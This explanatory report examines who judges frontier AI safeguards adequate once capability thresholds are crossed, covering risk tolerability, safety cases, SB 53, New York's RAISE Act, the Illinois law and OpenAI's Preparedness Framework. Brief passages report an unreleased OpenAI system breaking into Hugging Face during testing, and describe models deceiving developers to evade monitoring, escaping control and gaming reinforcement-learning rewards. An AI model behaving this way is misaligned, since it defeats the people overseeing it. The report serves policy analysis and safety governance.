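# Who decides whether frontier AI safeguards are adequate once a capability threshold is crossed

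## What would make safeguards adequate after a capability threshold is crossed?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are a type of foundation model, which developers train with very large amounts of data and computing power and then build into many products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples from March 2025, but newer models have since overtaken both.

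Much of what makes frontier AI models useful also makes them dangerous, since a model that helps chemists find new medicines may also help a terrorist find new toxins. Developers respond by setting capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as model capabilities, fixed in advance, at which additional safety measures become necessary. A developer might set one at the point where a model could guide someone with no scientific training through making a biological weapon. The developer includes the thresholds, the tests for them and the planned response in its frontier AI framework, its published protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it.

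A developer can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold, but it should add safeguards, and somebody has to judge whether they are enough to go ahead. Usually the developer makes that judgement itself.

### Safeguards and the risk they leave

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Misuse filters block dangerous requests or answers. For example, a second AI model might check each message and stop one that asks how to make a nerve agent. Access limits restrict who can use a capability, so a developer might offer its strongest hacking tools only to security firms whose identity it has checked. Monitoring how people use the model lets staff notice and close an account that keeps rephrasing the same forbidden question. Containment restricts what the model itself can reach, for instance by running an AI agent on a machine with no internet connection. Weight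 security protects the learned numbers that make up the model, for example by encrypting them and letting only a few staff copy them. A thief with the weights could run the model on other computers, where the developer's filters, access limits and monitoring would have no effect.

Safeguards often work in layers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose filters log every request they block. The developer bans users whose requests are repeatedly blocked, and uses identity checks to make it hard for them to open new accounts. It also pays rewards for "jailbreaks" (prompts that get past the safeguards) and retrains its models on new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

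Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any mitigation, from residual risk, the level that remains afterwards (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). People in the field don't expect residual risk to be zero, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that even perfectly designed safety policies will let some serious harms through. Safeguards are adequate if the residual risk is low enough to go ahead.

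### Three judgements inside one word

People who call safeguards adequate may mean that the remaining risk is tolerable, that the evidence shows the safeguards keep risk below the tolerable level, or that the developer did what it promised. Each judgement draws on different kinds of knowledge.

How much risk to tolerate is a value judgement. Koessler and colleagues break it down into how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of further safeguards should count, and which way to err when estimates are uncertain. Experiments can't settle whether faster drug discovery justifies a given increase in the risk of a biological attack. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, took a similar view of nuclear reactors. Its report *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) leaves the final judgement to the people who have to bear the risk,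 with experts advising them. It also distinguishes a tolerable risk, which people live with for some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible, from an acceptable one, which they take more or less as it stands.

Whether the safeguards keep risk below the chosen level is mainly a technical question. It depends on how often the filters fail, how many people try to get past them and what those who succeed can do. Values still affect the standard of proof, since someone who fears a missed danger more than a needless delay will ask for stronger evidence before release.

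An auditor with access to a developer's files could check whether it kept its promises, such as running the tests it had named and switching on the filters before launch, without judging how much risk is tolerable. The auditor may learn little about safety from this, because a developer can fully comply with a lax framework and still release a dangerous model, or release a safe one despite missing a reporting deadline under a strict framework.

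### A worked example

The figures here are invented. Suppose that people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a model for mass harm, and that each success carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. For small risks, the yearly figure is roughly

attempts × share that gets through × chance of catastrophe per success.

If people make 1,000 attempts a year to cause a catastrophe with a model, and each attempt that isn't blocked has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 63% without filters. Filters that stop 99% of attempts would let 10 through and reduce that risk to about 1%. Stopping 99.9% would let one through and reduce it to about 0.1%.

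| Attempts a year | Share stopped | Successes | Chance of catastrophe per success | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 1 in 100 | about 1% |

As the lower rows of the table show, the whole gain from the better filters disappears if the developer has underestimated either the number of attempts or the harm from each success by a factor of ten. The filter rate is the easiest of these inputs to measure, but testers still need about 300 attempts in a row without a success to be 95% confident that a filter misses fewer than 1% of attempts. For 0.1%, they need about 3,000. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would do. Real attackers learn from failure and share what works, so one good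 jailbreak on a public forum could make a 99.9% filter ineffective until the developer patches it.

Better testing can narrow all these estimates, but it cannot settle whether an annual risk of 1%, or 0.1%, is acceptable. If nothing changed for ten years, the weaker filters would leave a chance of catastrophe of nearly 10% over the decade, and the stronger ones about 1%. Two people who agree on every measurement could still disagree about the release, because one may find even the smaller figure outrageous for a commercial product while the other would tolerate it for a model that speeds up vaccine research.

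### The safety case

Engineers in other high-risk fields use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard and applies it to AI misuse. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has four parts: the objectives the system must meet to be safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Scope matters in AI because a case for a chat assistant behind filters would not cover the same model once anyone could download its weights.

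Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer can no longer argue that it is unable to do serious harm, so the case for its safety has to rest on the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, worked through an example of such a case for misuse by novices. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the ways someone might cause the harm in question. A red team with an incentive to get past the safeguards then tries to obtain useful answers, and the developer plots how many requests each member gets answered against the hours spent. Red-teamers who would have been banned keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their total, based on a separate test of how long it takes to get round the identity checks. This gives an estimate of how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, which is more informative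 than a single pass rate.

The developer next feeds that estimate into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The model estimates risk from the time a novice would need to cause harm and the time novices are willing to spend, both without the assistant and with the safeguarded assistant. The difference between the two risk estimates is the risk the release adds. If it exceeds a set risk threshold, the developer does not deploy. After release, the red team continues its work, and the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes the threshold. Clymer and colleagues' example allows a month for this, a figure they call arbitrary.

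This procedure is demanding, and its conclusion depends on its assumptions. The case covers individuals with little experience and less than $30,000, which excludes states and well-funded groups. It also assumes that the red team is more capable on average than real novices, and that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. The method can show that risk is below T, but T is an input that the developer derives by putting a number on the risk levels in its own framework. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in safety-critical engineering, a "risk owner" or duty holder decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. A frontier developer in this role accepts risk largely on behalf of people outside the company.

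### How other safety fields fix tolerable risk

Some industries work to a numerical safety limit. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) expresses the same idea in words by defining an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody should expect during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the FAA, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

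HSE published the reasoning behind its nuclear limits, which it set by comparing risks and judging what was fair, using statistics at every step. It began with the risks that British workers already ran. A yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group ordinarily accepted, so HSE made that the limit for workers. For a member of the public near a large industrial plant, it set a limit ten times stricter, 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. After a public inquiry into a planned reactor at Hinkley Point, it adopted 1 in 100,000 as the benchmark for new nuclear stations. Below about 1 in a million, roughly the risk of electrocution at home, it considered further costly improvements unreasonable.

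For risks between the upper limit and the level of broad acceptability, British law requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The meaning comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* sets out for inspectors. The operator must adopt a safety measure unless it can prove that the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a measure can cost more than it is worth and still be compulsory. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is plainly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

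To apply ALARP to the invented example, suppose the catastrophe would kill 1,000 people and moving from 99% to 99.9% filters costs $5 million a year. The upgrade cuts the yearly risk by 0.9 percentage points, which averts nine expected deaths at a little over half a million dollars each. A regulator applying ALARP would very likely require it. Even with the better filters, the developer might not be allowed to release the model, since a risk above the upper limit is intolerable however much the developer has spent on reducing it.

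Finding that upper limit is harder for a catastrophe than for a single death. HSE's figures above concern the risk to one individual. Regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people, and those limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite British limits for the transport of dangerous substances under which a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident with 1,000 deaths is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels set those two levels at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. The designers of the Thames Barrier worked to a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 a year that a freak tide would overtop it. A yearly risk of 0.1% matches the Thames figure but is ten times the level that the British transport limit rules out. Choosing which precedent to follow is part of the value judgement, though a barrier against natural floods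 is an odd precedent for a product that creates a new hazard.

These approaches are hard to apply to frontier AI because the evidence is limited. ALARP decisions usually rely on established good practice. Where a new technology has none, HSE tells its inspectors to work from first principles and compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Numerical limits require risk estimates, which for AI are based on few past incidents and a lot of expert opinion. Limits also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended in 2024 that developers use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the thresholds. They considered regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is too much. Some harms cannot be quantified. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, observes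 that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and that weighing these against AI's benefits requires political and ethical judgement.

Frontier developers now usually use capability thresholds to decide whether risk is acceptable. These thresholds are an awkward substitute for a limit on risk because they are based on what someone could do with a model and mostly leave out how likely anyone is to do it. Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers often apply them without a safety margin for testing errors or weaker-than-expected safeguards. Many developers measure only marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to a baseline that may be a competitor's latest release. Suppose each new model may add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk from existing models. After ten releases, the yearly risk could have risen by about 1 percentage point,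 even though every developer stayed within its own limit.

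## What do US state laws require developers to say about their safeguards?

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first US state law on frontier AI safety, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. She signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. The three laws share a core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, so California's text is a good guide to all three.

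Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These figures determine only who has to obey the law and are not capability thresholds.

All three legislatures define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Lawmakers set numerical thresholds for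 the size of the harm but not for its probability. A developer that estimates the yearly chance of such an incident at 1 in 100 therefore has the same duties as one that estimates it at 1 in 10,000, as long as both risks count as material, and neither estimate bars a release.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. So a developer can't disregard a weapon recipe just because a competitor's model already supplies it, although some developers measure marginal risk that way. The exclusion may matter little in practice, since SB 53 prescribes no method for calculating risk.

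### What the framework has to describe

Under section 22757.12(a) of SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. Four of them bear most directly on whether safeguards are adequate: capability thresholds, mitigations (the statute's word for safeguards), the review of those mitigations before deployment, and the use of third parties. The other six are technical standards, updates to the framework, security of unreleased model weights, safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from the developer's own use of its models.

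Paragraph (2) requires the developer to describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. These may include several tiers. The text allows a developer to set a threshold where a model can coach a novice through making a known pathogen, or only where a model can help a trained virologist design a new one. A developer with only the higher threshold could release a model that coaches novices, and its own framework might not require any extra safeguards.

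Paragraph (3) requires the developer to describe how it applies mitigations "based on the results" of its threshold assessments. It does not specify which mitigations to use or how well they must work, so a filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests and one that stops 99.9% would both satisfy it.

Paragraph (4) requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments and the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Covering internal use matters because a developer can use a powerful model in its own research for months before the public hears of it. But SB 53 does not define "adequacy" or "extensively", specify who must carry out the review, or require the developer to hold back a model that fails it. A framework could therefore describe a review in which the chief executive reads the test results and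 decides, or one in which an independent board applies a numerical limit on residual risk.

Paragraph (5) covers the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations. It doesn't give evaluators a right of access, a minimum amount of time or a veto. A developer that hires no third parties might argue that it meets the requirement by explaining why it hired none. A court could reject that argument, since a requirement to describe how a developer uses third parties seems to assume that it uses them. Even on that reading, the developer would choose the evaluators and could release the model whatever they concluded.

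The framework describes the developer's general approach. The developer also publishes a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, which can be part of a longer system card (the technical document that many developers already issue with a model). A large frontier developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a release from these summaries, but they may not see them until the model is released, because the deadline is "before, or concurrently with" deployment. An outside expert who spotted a serious gap in the safeguards would often find it after users already had the model.

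Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some redactions are easy to justify, since publishing exactly how a filter works would help people get past it. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the concerns behind the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

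### What California can punish

The California Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for a civil penalty on four grounds:

- It failed to publish or send in a compliant document.
- It failed to report a safety incident.
- It made a false or misleading statement of the kind that the Act prohibits.
- It failed to comply with its own framework.

The civil penalty under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect it. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a court might have to decide whether a safeguard missing for 30 days is one violation or 30.

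The phrase "compliant document" gives the Attorney General some influence over content. A framework that left out third parties, or covered safeguards in a single empty sentence, might fail to describe how the developer approaches them. The developer could then comply by adding a fuller description, even if it only explained at length why the developer relies on one weak filter.

The ban on false statements bears more directly on the substance of a developer's safeguards. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Suppose a developer announces that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with nerve agents, but its own red team got past them in a fifth of its attempts. The Attorney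 General could use the red team's results to show that the announcement was misleading, without having to establish what failure rate was acceptable. The first ban also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

The ban does not cover a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive's sincere belief is therefore not enough if the evidence in front of the company plainly contradicted it. If a developer declared its safeguards sufficient and the Attorney General sued, a court would have to decide whether the company had reasonable grounds for that claim. This is the closest SB 53 comes to an outside judgement of adequacy.

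Such a case would still be hard to win. Experts disagree about how to turn a filter's failure rate into a probability of catastrophe, and a developer that followed one respectable estimate could probably show that it had acted reasonably. A cautious developer could also avoid the dispute by publishing its test results and its decision to release without calling the safeguards sufficient. The court would be judging what the developer said, so a reckless release that was honestly described would not violate this part of the Act.

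Developers can also change their promises. Each must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The justification does not need any official's approval. The text does not make clear which version binds the developer between the change and its publication.

### Two developers under the same law

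Suppose developers A and B each release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. In its framework, A promises one safeguard, a basic filter on dangerous requests, and switches it on before launch. B promises a better filter, monitoring, and identity checks for anyone who asks about advanced biology, but releases its model before the identity checks are ready.

The table illustrates this using the earlier example's invented figures of 1,000 attempts a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a successful attempt causes a catastrophe.

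| Developer | Safeguards promised | Safeguards at launch | Share of attempts stopped | Yearly risk | Kept to its framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Filter | Filter | 90% | about 10% | Yes |
| B | Filter, monitoring, identity checks | Filter, monitoring | 99% | about 1% | No |

B has broken the law and could owe up to $1 million, although its model carries about a tenth as much risk as A's. A has complied, provided its framework covers all ten matters and it has told the truth about its filter. If A wrote that it considers a 10% yearly risk acceptable, SB 53 would not let the Attorney General penalise it for that choice.

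Penalising B is reasonable because governments and customers may have relied on its promise of identity checks, and published frameworks would be unreliable if developers could drop parts of them whenever a launch date approached. But B could have avoided the penalty without making anyone safer. It could have lawfully released the same model on the same day if it had left identity checks out of its framework from the start, or if it had amended the framework before launch and published a justification within 30 days.

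A specific promise is also easier to enforce than a vague one. If B had promised "identity checks for all users who ask about advanced biology", the Attorney General would only have to show that B released the model without them. If B had promised "safeguards proportionate to the risk", it could argue that a filter and monitoring were proportionate, and the Attorney General would have to prove otherwise without a statutory standard. After the penalty, B's lawyer would probably recommend the vaguer promise next time.

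Publication, however, puts pressure on developers to strengthen their safeguards. Journalists, customers and competing developers can compare the two frameworks and ask why A has only one filter. If a hospital or a government department refuses to buy from A, it has some reason to improve, though the people most exposed to a biological attack are mostly not its customers.

### What the state receives and what it can refuse

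A large frontier developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The Office keeps these summaries confidential. It receives no equivalent filing about public releases, but it can read the developer's public transparency report.

All frontier developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole the weights of a model that had crossed a capability threshold, the developer would therefore have no duty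 under this provision to report the theft until somebody was hurt. One kind of event counts even without an injury: a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

If thousands of people got past a developer's filters but none of them went on to cause a catastrophe, the developer would usually not have to report it. This limits what officials can learn about safeguards, because catastrophes are rare and near misses are some of the best available evidence on whether safeguards work.

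The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027 it publishes a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The regulations it may adopt concern which federal incident-reporting rules can substitute for California's. The Department of Technology recommends each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

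No official can use these powers to reject a framework, order an extra safeguard or postpone a release. SB 53 also gives the Office no express right to inspect the test data behind a summary or the unredacted version of a published document. The Attorney General might obtain both in a lawsuit, but would first need reason to suspect a violation. Developers therefore still certify their own safeguards, as they did before the law, but they now have a duty to publish and can be penalised for dishonesty.

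### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter act that banned deployments posing a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The amendment, bill S.8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced that text with one that closely resembles SB 53. The Illinois General Assembly copied most of the same provisions into its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

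| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework does | "Describes how" the developer "approaches" ten matters | "Describes in detail how" the developer "handles" the same ten | Same wording as California |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
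| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Minimum level of safeguards in the framework provisions | None | None | None |

The words "in detail" could make a difference in New York. A framework that promises only "appropriate safeguards" just about describes an approach, but it hardly describes in detail how the developer handles anything. The state would have a stronger case against the vague promise that B's lawyer might recommend in the earlier example, but no better case against A, which could describe its single filter in full detail.

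New York has also given its officials the power to make rules. Pozza and colleagues report that this power belongs to the new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office could greatly help outside scrutiny by using it to specify how much detail is enough, for instance by requiring developers to state the residual risk they will accept. A rule that capped the risk itself would go well beyond the disclosure duties in the amended Act. A developer would have an obvious argument that the legislature had just removed a limit on deployment and could not have meant the office to restore one.

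The new office also has slightly more say over routine reporting than its Californian counterpart. A developer needs the office's agreement to submit summaries on internal use on any schedule other than quarterly, while in California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule itself. The two laws impose the same duties on false statements, including the exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

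In Illinois, the framework duty begins in January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The Act differs most from California's law in requiring an annual compliance audit by an independent third party.

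From January 2027, the Illinois Act bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file with the emergency management agency. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but not the model or its safeguards. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The agency decides the form of the statement, collects fees and can recommend changes to the Act, but the Act doesn't authorise it to set rules on how good safeguards must be.

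### "Trust but verify"

In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended principles to California that they described as "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and advise the state on putting it into practice. They start from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims about the risks and about how well their practices work.

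There is a reasonable case for not writing a required filter rate into a statute. A legislature that had picked a figure in 2025 might have chosen the wrong test, and developers would have had a reason to aim for that figure even if it no longer reflected the danger. Requiring all large developers to publish their methods lets outsiders compare approaches before any becomes compulsory. It also makes a previously voluntary practice harder to abandon. California's lawmakers noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

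Politics also favoured the lighter design. Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Critics had objected to its new liability for AI harms, its requirement that models have shutdown capabilities, and its identity checks on cloud computing customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as more flexible, with requirements that companies can fill in as best practices develop. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that across the states the most demanding bills failed and those close to existing industry practice became law. The resulting state laws still have wide reach, because lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

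Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law provides no systematic way to check compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough", but he called it a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Forum adds that other critics consider even these requirements a burden that could hold back innovation.

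The text of the Act supports the complaint about verification. California officials receive summaries that the developer wrote, based on tests that the developer chose. Reports from employees, whom the Act protects when they report dangers, are one of the few ways contrary evidence could reach those officials. Singer and colleagues partly agree. They write that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and that SB 53 should not be the last word on governing advanced AI. Three contributors to their report have since moved to organisations with a direct stake in the law. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report lists these moves and states that all three finished their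 work on it beforehand.

Better verification would not let California reject a safeguard as inadequate. Even if the state had inspectors in every laboratory, a perfect check under the current text would establish only that A switched on its one filter and described it honestly. To object to the 10% risk, the inspectors would need a standard that the legislature chose not to write. Lawmakers in California and New York seem to have known this. Both legislatures said in their findings that they intended to create more transparency. They also said that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but neither made such care a duty backed by a penalty.

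## How do developers decide that their own safeguards are enough?

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards, but the developer chooses the criteria. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies commonly include conditions for halting development, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updates, but each developer takes its own approach to risk.

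OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the process from test results to release. It centres on two reports, one on what a model can do and one on its safeguards. OpenAI notes that this pairing parallels Anthropic's.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High biological threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical threshold if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help once connected to the right equipment.

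OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, the safeguards must also meet that standard during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53 sets a lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 people killed or gravely injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that could help someone kill 200 people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 but fall below the framework's threshold. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many lesser harms.

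OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of the same approach to SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI says that the two documents together describe its practices, and that the Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond the law. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, its lawyers could argue that the promise was voluntary and that SB 53 did not require the company to keep it. The Attorney General could reply that OpenAI itself presents the documents as a pair.

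### One decision, step by step

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that may be able to coach a novice through making a known pathogen. Under its framework, staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. They test a version that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company.

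The group can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for closer study, such as laboratory trials or testing by outside experts. It makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, not just the scores.

If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI staff list the plausible ways the planned release could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a score it must reach. For misuse, OpenAI can argue that users can't extract the dangerous capability, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Each known route to harm must be covered by at least one of these claims.

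OpenAI's examples of suitable evidence include how often red-teamers succeed with given resources, how quickly staff patch a new jailbreak, and how many accounts a red-teamer can open without detection. It used to run the capability tests again on the safeguarded model, but in 2025 it called that approach flawed. A model can refuse every question in a test and still answer the same questions when a user disguises them.

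The findings go into a Safeguards Report, which covers the routes to harm, the evidence on each safeguard, the residual risk, and any notable limitations. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. The framework instructs the group to keep any further demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

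The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. That person accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster".

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But the framework does not require the committee to approve a release. If the board reversed a decision after release, OpenAI could withdraw the model from its own service but could not retrieve instructions that users had already obtained.

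OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments and, for models beyond the High threshold, information about the safeguards, though it may redact or summarise either. It involves outside testers if it thinks a deployment warrants them and good testing is available, so it can complete the full procedure, from first test to release, without an outsider seeing the evidence.

### Reviews before release, and safety cases

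In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A review just before public release would have come too late to prevent this. The next month, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

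OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. But when it named Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September, *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 version. That version has no safeguard standard for Critical models and only requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified one. *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, which shows that OpenAI can write the standard after it has the model.

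OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the newer practice more fully. A model now goes through three stages: research in a sealed-off environment, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to outsiders. It needs a safety review before moving to the next stage, and at each stage OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach.

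The evidence that safeguards are enough changes with the stage of a model's development. During research, OpenAI assumes that it can't yet fully trust the model's behaviour and relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that once employees start using a model for practical work, they may give it access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. Safety then depends more on how the model behaves and whether monitors notice misconduct in time.

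These reviews cover more of a model's life than the 2025 framework did, but the post is vaguer about who conducts them. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. The 2025 framework makes the group responsible for assessing the safeguards of every covered deployment. The word "may" could reflect the larger number of decisions, many of them too small for a senior committee. It could also let staff move a model to the next stage without consulting the group.

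In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also called for developers to justify continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run with structured safety documentation. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, which can also reward cheating or getting round restrictions. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations when a model misbehaves.

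OpenAI wrote that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. In September it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and said that the new requirements slowed its releases.

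A safety case would improve on a loose collection of test results because a reviewer can find the weak step in its argument. But if OpenAI sets the objective, writes the case and accepts the argument, it is still certifying its own safeguards, though with a better method.

### Room for interpretation

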